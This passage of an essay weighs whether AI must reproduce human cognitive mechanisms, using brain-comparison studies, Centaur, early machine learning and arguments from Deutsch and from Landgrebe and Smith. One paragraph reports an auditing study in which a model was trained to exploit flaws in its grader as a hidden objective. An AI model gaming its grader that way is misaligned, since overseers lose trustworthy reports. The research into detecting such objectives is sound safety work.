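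None of these measures settles what a representation is about. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to flies and to any other small, dark, moving dot, so it is unclear whether they represent flies or dots. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis faces the same problem, because a correlation with something in the world fits several accounts of what a network represents. Two models could therefore group things the same way without sharing a concept.

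### Better vision models, worse models of the brain

Comparisons with brains once seemed to be strong evidence for convergence. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area in primates. For several years, networks that recognised objects better also matched these neurons better.

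In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf tested whether this would continue. They trained more than 600 vision networks under controlled conditions, varying their design, their size and the number of training images. To compare a network with neurons, they fitted weighted sums of its units' activity to recordings from primates looking at 90 per cent of the images, then predicted the neurons' responses to the rest. To compare behaviour, they checked whether the network confused the same objects as primates. A score of 1 was the best possible match on either test.

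They then fitted a curve to each set of results, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

| Training computation | Match to behaviour | Match to neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² operations | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.73 | 0.47 |

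The last two rows extrapolate the curves. With unlimited computation, the match to behaviour would approach 1, while the match to neurons would level off at 0.48. If the curves hold, networks of this kind could eventually make the same mistakes as primates while their internal activity remained quite different.

Some of these results support the few-solutions argument. Training on handwritten digits, an easy task, barely improved the match to the brain, while training on varied photographs improved it a lot. Networks with different designs also matched the brain about equally well when they had enough data. Gokce and Schrimpf found that a harder task brings networks closer to the brain, but only up to a point.

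Beyond that point, the match may get worse. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the match to primate neurons rose until networks correctly labelled about 70 per cent of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The match declined among more accurate networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, modelled these neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

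To find out why, the team used a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. The most human-like network accounted for about half of the variation in these markings, and more accurate networks did worse. Some relied on the background, textures or even watermarks, which help identify objects in internet photographs but would not help a monkey in a forest.

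Linsley and colleagues reversed some of this divergence by training networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked. Those networks matched primate neurons better, and their weaknesses were more like those of humans. So the networks could learn more human-like strategies, but ordinary training for accuracy did not produce them.

A supporter of the few-solutions argument can reply that labelling photographs is too easy. Animals also use vision to move around, catch things and avoid being eaten, and watermarks might be useless to a network that had to do all of this. That is a reasonable prediction, but someone has to say in advance how hard the task must be. Otherwise, any network's failure to resemble a brain can be blamed on its task being too easy.

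### Language models and human reasoning

Language models show a similar pattern. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared models with the human language network, a set of brain areas that respond strongly to language. It tested models of eight sizes, each at 34 points during training on up to 300 billion word fragments. During training, the models' match to brain activity followed their command of grammar more closely than their knowledge and reasoning ability. Once models predicted the next word better than people, further improvement no longer came with a closer match.

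Larger models were not reliably more brain-like either, after the team controlled for the number of features available for the comparison, which counts against the prediction that they would be. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because people reason mainly with brain areas outside the language network. A model could become less like the language network as it improves and still come to resemble those other areas.

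Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI reasoning more directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking one's own progress and going back to an earlier step. They then looked for these elements in more than 170,000 written solutions by AI models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud.

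People used more abstraction and monitored their own thinking more, while models tended to list possibilities and work through them in order. Models relied on this rigid approach even on loosely defined problems, where more varied reasoning succeeded more often. They seldom reasoned in other ways unprompted, but prompting them to follow a more successful structure raised their performance on some complex problems by 60 per cent or more.

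Fifty-four recordings are a small sample of human reasoning, and verbal reports are weak evidence of how either people or models reason. Still, the contrast is striking because these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If there were only one good way to reason, it should have been easy for them to learn.

### Centaur and its critics

In *Nature* in 2025, Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model designed to behave like a person. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did. It also remained accurate when the experiments' cover stories were changed. After the extra training, its internal activity also predicted people's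 brain activity better than before. Binz and colleagues presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's match with human choices as evidence that it shares human mechanisms. Its developers trained it specifically to match human choices, so its success is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

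Their main example is a game about space travel. In each round, the player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a rocket lands on its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while someone who thinks ahead will switch to the rocket that usually goes to that planet. People vary in how much they use each strategy, and Centaur reproduced that variation.

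The score for predicting people's choices is:

score = −average of ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or 0.693. Da Pelo's team gave five general-purpose models a file of information about the game and sampled their answers repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. The table's last column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the system gave to people's actual choices.

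| System | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with reward information | 0.54 | 58% |
| Specialised psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without reward information | 0.67 | 51% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues take the second row to suggest that Centaur's success is not very special. But the file listed what each alien would hand over in the current round, which a human player cannot know before choosing. Without that information, the general models did little better than guessing. So the experiment does not show that general models predict people as well as Centaur does when given the same information. It does support the broader point about mechanisms, because a system that could look up the rewards, which no human player could do, came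 close to Centaur's score.

Their test of brain activity has a similar weakness. They asked general models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the game, and the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with real recordings. But the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, so the models may mostly have reproduced it. The result shows how easily a high correlation can arise, but it isn't comparable with Centaur's peak of about 0.37, which came from using Centaur's internal activity to predict brain recordings.

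LAPITHS, the team's framework for judging such claims, also compares a system's design with psychological theories of the task. Centaur failed on three of the four requirements:

- It does not update its weights as it plays, while people are thought to adjust their expectations after each reward.
- It has no built-in step for combining the chances of reaching each planet with the value of what is there.
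- It lacks the human limit of about three or four items in working memory.

It did meet the fourth, keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. The team based these judgments largely on Centaur's design. Training might have produced an internal equivalent of the planning step, which only interpretability work could reveal.

Other critics tested Centaur in conditions where imitating past answers and thinking like a person lead to different behaviour, which makes their results better evidence than another comparison of scores. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option, and Centaur often kept choosing as people had under the original instructions. It seems to have relied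 partly on patterns in the training data that had little to do with understanding the task.

### Imitation or convergence

Centaur is an extreme case of a problem with language models in general. They learn from human text and ratings, so a model that resembles a person may be imitating people rather than converging on the only mechanism that works. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that AI researchers often set out to build human-like systems and may miss other kinds of intelligence as a result.

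Training a machine to imitate people could still give it some human mechanisms. Predicting what a person will write next may be easier for a system that represents beliefs and goals much as people do. But this would show only that a network can learn those mechanisms from text, not that every capable system needs them.

Systems that did not learn from people provide a better test. AlphaZero rediscovered popular human chess openings, which suggests that some ideas depend more on the game than on the player. In vision, the early layers of many networks learn to detect edges at particular angles, as do neurons in the first visual area of the primate brain. The labels on the training photographs contain no information about edge detectors, so the networks are not imitating a human answer. This is probably the clearest case of convergence between brains and machines, although engineers borrowed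 part of the networks' design from research on animal vision.

An edge detector or a chess opening is a very small part of a mind. To test whether generally capable systems come to resemble human minds, researchers would need a system about as capable as a person that had learned without human text, choices or ratings, and nobody has built one.

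## Whether people can build what they do not understand

Premise 2 of the argument for a limit on AI's power is that people can reproduce a mechanism only as far as they understand it, an idea older than the electronic computer. If the premise is false, the replication claim could be true and still set no limit, because training or copying might give a machine the right mechanisms without anyone understanding them.

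### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it should not be expected to create anything new and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On a strict reading, this is true of every computer since, but people may know how to order a machine to learn.

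In his 1950 reply, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had seen no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, and that this did not rule them out. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that did learn. Turing added that machines often surprised him, because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. But a programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have little idea what it will do.

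Turing's most important reply was about learning. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that imitated an adult mind, even if none of their work was wasted. He suggested writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educating it. The experimenter would see how well one child machine learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution but expected it to be faster, partly because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a way to fix it. On this account, understanding speeds up the search but isn't required for it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

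This was mostly speculation. Turing had taught a simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Programs that outplay their authors

Chess made the question concrete. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (February 1950) predicted that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, who could respond by weakening its play. Two years later the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked in the title of a paper whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He thought it could, if it had a source of random variation and a way to keep whatever worked. The variation would supply moves the designer had never thought of, and the results of games would show which were good.

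Ashby (1956) extended the idea to intelligence in general. Producing a list of possible answers takes little intelligence, while choosing the right one is hard. A program that does the choosing can therefore show more intelligence than the person who wrote it.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, put this to the test on an IBM computer. His program looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the best move for itself and that its opponent would choose the worst for it. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as control of the centre:

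score = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + w₃ × (feature 3) + …

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In one, the program stored the positions it met with their scores. A stored score already reflected a three-move search, so finding that position at the end of a new three-move search amounted to looking six moves ahead. In the other, the program adjusted the weights as it played. The program could learn to play better than Samuel in eight to ten hours of playing time. It was still much weaker than the best human players, and in 1965 the world champion won all four games he played against it by mail.

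Samuel did need to understand something about checkers. He gave the program a list of features that he thought might matter, although he did not know how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. He also had to tell the program that having more pieces than the opponent was an advantage. If he had told it the opposite, it would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. All his attempts to score positions without the usual checkers concepts failed.

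Even so, the program ended up with a better way of judging positions than its author had, which contradicts premise 2 for this narrow ability. AlphaZero later learned without such a list of features. Both programs had a clear test of success, because the rules of a game determine who has won.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves revived the premise in 2011 for human-level AI. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would far exceed human abilities by about 2045. According to extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They said scientists had only begun to gain this understanding, and that a "complexity brake" would slow their progress, because each advance in understanding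 a natural system tends to reveal further complications.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in more detail. It allows for three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, so their argument did not depend entirely on premise 2. They accepted that machines might surpass people one day, so their claim was about speed, not a permanent limit. AI Impacts objects that they offered no measure of how fast either brain science or AI was advancing, or how far it had to go, which makes the date hard to assess.

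Kurzweil replied that there was less to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. He estimated that it holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, and concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns on an enormous scale. He also observed that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs similar tasks.

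That last observation has held up. Large language models appeared within about a decade, and no comparable advance in the theory of human cognition came before them. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it has not held back AI as Allen and Greaves expected.

### Deutsch and the theory of creativity

The physicist David Deutsch made a more philosophical case in *Creative Blocks*, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He was certain that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he held that AI research had made no progress towards it in sixty years because nobody understood creativity, the ability to produce new explanations. In his view, people produce explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described,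 and a machine that merely turns experiences and rewards into behaviour does not do this. He compared building AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough, a line highlighted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014).

Deutsch's best argument is that programmers cannot specify in advance the right output of a program meant to produce a new explanation. For example, to specify the right output of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, a programmer would already need the explanation. Deutsch also argued that an evolutionary search cannot find a program that passes the Turing test, because the judges would need the ability that the search is meant to find.

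Readers debated this question in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion. One pointed out that a search can make progress with an imperfect way of judging candidates, as long as it gives some information about which are better. Another argued that a computer could check proposed explanations of dark matter against existing data. The same reader said that creativity is "just search", and someone replied that this is about as helpful as calling dark matter "just physics".

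The replies are right that recognising success can be much easier than achieving it. Genewein and colleagues, for example, mention an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step without being able to find proofs itself. Pre-training has an even easier test, because existing text always supplies the next fragment, so nobody has to define good grammar or good sense. Qualities such as judgement or taste are much harder to test, and the real obstacle there is the shortage of tests rather than the lack of a theory of creativity.

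Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It* takes its title from one of Deutsch's sayings. A speaker in it concludes from the saying that people can't program AGI because they don't understand it. This does not follow, because the saying means that anyone who understands something can program it. The conclusion requires the reverse, that anyone who can program something understands it, and Samuel's program is a counterexample to that.

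In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*, Deutsch has since accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He would be convinced that a future GPT-8 was generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The test covers the machine and its history, and the result does not depend on what its builders know. If GPT-8 passed after ordinary training, Deutsch would have to accept that people had built an AGI without first having a theory of creativity.

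### Evolution as a builder

The usual reply to premise 2 is that human intelligence came from a process that involved no understanding. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, makes this point about both natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection produced brains over many rounds of variation and selection, and gradient descent produces AI systems that translate and write code without anyone specifying how they should work.

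Evolution may still be a poor guide to what engineers can do with the computing power available to them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computing power it would take to repeat a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons in each, on a generous assumption | 10⁵ |
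| Neurons in all animals, allowing ten times the insect total | 10²⁵ |
| Years of evolution to simulate per year of computing | 10⁹ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰, depending on detail |

Multiplying the last three rows gives 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10³¹, a thousand times less than their own inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computation by avoiding evolution's waste, such as constantly producing mutations that are always lethal and the long contest between immune systems and parasites. But they could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

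Developers have made much progress without repeating evolution's search. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even a year of computing at Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure would take about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, trillions of times more. One reason for the difference is that gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight, whereas the only feedback in natural selection is whether an animal left descendants. Another is that language models are trained on human writing, so they benefit from the results of evolution and human culture.

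Shulman and Bostrom also warn that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. How much weaker depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Clever animals that evolved their intelligence independently, such as the crows discussed earlier, provide a little more evidence, because people would exist to ask the question even if crows had never become clever. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

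A process that succeeded by using enormous resources, or by luck, still succeeded without understanding, so neither objection saves premise 2. The objections do matter to whether engineers could repeat that success, but the best evidence on that question now comes from training runs rather than the fossil record.

### No free lunch

A mathematical objection starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. Roughly, they show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible world. A method can do better than chance only if its inductive bias suits the world it is in. According to the objection, somebody must therefore understand the world well enough to choose the right bias.

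Suppose a lamp is on or off on each of three days. A learner sees the first two days and predicts the third. One learner, Repeat, predicts that day 3 will match day 2. Another, Switch, predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences of on (1) and off (0).

| Sequence | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | right | wrong |
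| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |
| **Total** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

No learner can get more than four out of eight right. Whatever happens on the first two days, the lamp is on next in one possible sequence and off in another, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

Now suppose the lamp never changes more than once in three days. That excludes 010 and 101. Repeat is right in four of the remaining six sequences and Switch in two, so Repeat has the better bias for this world.

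A builder can discover this without knowing anything about the lamp. She tries both learners on 300 old records. If the six sequences are equally common, Repeat gets about 200 right and Switch about 100, so she keeps Repeat. She may never find out that the lamp changes at most once, or why.

Choosing a learner by its past performance is also a way of learning. Its bias is the assumption that what worked before will keep working, and the theorem applies to it too. If all eight sequences were equally likely, past performance wouldn't help predict future performance. For the choice to work, the world must have some regularity and the builder must find a method that exploits it, but she doesn't have to know what the regularity is. Natural selection gave brains their biases in this way, and AI developers have chosen many features of their networks because those features did well in trials.

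### Understanding the recipe and understanding the product

A builder might understand how a system learns, what it has learned, or both. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, relies on this distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, they write the learning algorithm, and that algorithm produces the program that plays. Byrnes compares the engineers' code to a human genome, the training to a person's learning over a lifetime, and the trained program to the way an adult thinks. He expects people to invent and understand AGI's learning algorithm without having to understand everything it learns.

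His reason is that automated search works best for algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run. A program that recognises trucks is like this, since it can label thousands of pictures a second but must capture all the shapes and colours that trucks come in. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, yet it depends on a few general principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again. Trying out millions of learning algorithms would take a great deal of computation, while a person can hope to think of a good one.

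Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and another that steers it. Byrnes thinks engineers could build AI modelled on the brain by working out the principles of the learning part and supplying their own rewards. They could ignore most of the rest, including the circuits that regulate the heartbeat or make people recoil from large spiders.

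If Byrnes is right, something like premise 2 is still true, in that people must understand the recipe. But this is a weak limit, because a short recipe can produce abilities far beyond anything its author could write down.

People may not always need to design even the training method. *AI-GAs* (2019) argues that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones throughout the history of machine learning. It proposes algorithms that would learn a network's layout, its learning method and its training environments. So far the evidence favors Byrnes, since people wrote the training methods behind the leading language models. Still, they may not fully understand those methods. Developers know what each step does, but they found many of the details by trial and error and often can't explain why the combination works so well.

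### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for a theory of learning by copying mechanisms that already work. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued against Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves disagreed. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could fully simulate from a diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

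Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports Allen and Greaves's argument. In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of each connection and much of how each neuron responds.

Research on the fruit fly gives Cannon some support. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule of adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total passed a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired too. Most of the predictions they checked against experiments were correct, although nobody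 had programmed in how flies feed.

In April 2025, the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections, and recordings of activity from tens of thousands of its neurons. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems linked the fly simulation to a simulated body, though separate software handled the details of walking. The fly model does not learn, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

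The fly results fit Sandberg and Bostrom's view that emulation requires knowledge of the parts but not of why the whole works. Kurzweil, too, told Allen that researchers must understand in detail how individual types of neuron work. At present they lack that knowledge even for the worm.

### What developers know about their models, and what more would buy

Developers of trained networks can inspect every weight and record every signal, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They still understand fairly little of what they see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described outsiders' alarm at this and set a target for Anthropic that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

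Progress since then has been mixed. One popular method breaks a network's activity into readable features, as Lindsey's team did to study addition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that such features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler tool, a single weighted sum of the network's activity, so the team gave the method lower priority. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who fully understood what training does to a model could presumably have predicted where its effects would fail to generalize.

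This ignorance has not stopped models from becoming more capable, but it does make them less reliable. Even partial understanding can help developers find out what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to identify the problem. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Without such access, developers have to rely on testing, which covers only a few of the situations a model will encounter. Testing also missed the weakness in KataGo until another program searched for it.

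Knowledge also improves efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, twice the older estimate of threefold. Over four years, a threefold annual gain reduces the computation needed by a factor of 81, and a sixfold gain by a factor of nearly 1,300. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, although he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

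Some of this progress does not reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs. A developer can find that a new setting halves the cost of training without learning anything about minds. Better theory would probably help developers find such changes with fewer experiments, much as Turing's experimenter could save time by tracing the cause of a weakness. Kaplan's remark about computing power suggests that researchers still have to run many experiments.

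### When AI is one of the builders

Premise 2 is about what people understand, but people now share the work of developing AI with AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

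Leading a project could still mean carrying out someone else's ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested more directly the ability to choose good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

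Eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments well is different from inventing a new theory of learning. In Epoch AI's tests, described earlier, models struggled to design experiments that its staff could act on. But *TasteVal* measures the skill that matters most if AI advances through many small improvements found by trial. It also shows a system outperforming experts at a task where their understanding has traditionally given them an advantage over blind search.

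A defender of premise 2 could reply that someone still understands the improvements, even if it is Claude. The premise would then be that builders of any kind can reproduce only what they understand. That would no longer support the understanding-limit claim, because the builders' understanding can grow with each generation of AI. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further, though they expect shortages and other frictions to slow the loop at some point.

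People would still be responsible for supervising the work, which is harder when they understand less of it. If Claude finds a cheaper way to train its successor, its supervisors can confirm the saving by running the new method and measuring the cost, but they can't as easily check whether the change has also given the successor a behavior that none of their tests will reveal.

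## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be modelled

People may come to understand the mind better, so present ignorance cannot show that AI has a permanent limit. Anyone who claims it does has to argue that no software can ever reproduce the mechanisms behind human intelligence, whoever writes it and however they train it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue for this conclusion. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They think engineers will never build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

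1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Step 2 is a strong form of the replication claim. Landgrebe and Smith intend the argument to cover neural networks and any other AI software anyone might invent.

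The book uses "complex" in a technical sense. In a review, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that it attributes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium, and their behaviour depends on context. They are also chaotic and non-ergodic. Simon's examples are the weather and the stock market.

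Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, who hold that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. But they argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to turn those laws into a usable model of it. They call building such a model mathematically impossible, like writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They also compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

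### A gamble that most players lose

Non-ergodicity is the formal core of the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a thousand times gets about the same average as a thousand people who roll it once each.

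They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who works on the role of ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds:

| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $225 |
| × 1.5 | × 0.6 | $90 |
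| × 0.6 | × 1.5 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 0.6 | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, yet three of the four players have lost money. The two growth rates are:

average over all players = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

typical for one player = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, average wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

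The gamble shows that an average over many histories can be a very poor guide to any one of them. It does not show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model, because a single sentence fully describes the gamble. A learner who watched one player for a few hundred rounds would discover both multipliers and the approximate odds, and could then calculate both growth rates. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so they need another reason to think that brains cannot be modelled.

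### Learning from the past

The reason they give concerns training data. Developers train a model to make few errors on a set of examples, and hope that it will make few errors in use:

training error = average error on the examples in the training set

true error = expected error on new examples

A model's error on its training examples is a good guide to its error on new ones only if there are enough training examples and the new ones come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that no training set covers, so low training error does not guarantee that a model will perform well.

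This problem differs from the one in the gamble, where the odds never change and past rounds are therefore an excellent guide to future ones. A model can still succeed in a changing world, although its success is no longer guaranteed. For example, a network that has learned a general method of addition will get new sums right even if the mix of sums changes completely. Whether a model still works after a change depends on which regularities it has learned and whether they still hold. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no model can learn the regularities that matter in human life.

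People also have to learn from a limited past, since evolution and a single lifetime shape each brain and neither supplies data from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people can respond well to new situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But their reply describes the ability without explaining why a computer could not have it. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious, vital power that machines lack, but Landgrebe and Smith can't claim this because they are materialists.

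### Can a neural network represent any behaviour?

One response to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved for common kinds of neural network in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and choose any margin of error, however small. Some network *g* with a single layer of hidden units then satisfies:

largest difference between f(x) and g(x) < margin of error

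If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, it seems a large enough network could reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They are right, so the theorem cannot show that AGI is achievable. They add that it covers only fixed functions on bounded inputs, whereas the behaviour of complex systems follows no stable function and keeps entering new states.

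The lack of a stable function is a weaker objection if the model's input includes the person's whole history. Someone may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but by Friday that person has had four more days of experience, so a fixed function can give both answers. It can also give probabilities, in case the behaviour is partly random. However, including the history makes the function to be learned vastly larger, so it is still disputed whether training can find it.

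### Can a computer simulate a brain's physics?

A deeper response relies on a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had to specify a quantum computer because ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate a brain.

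Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs the equations for the brain and its exact starting state. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so nobody could obtain either.
- Even an exact simulation would follow only one possible history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

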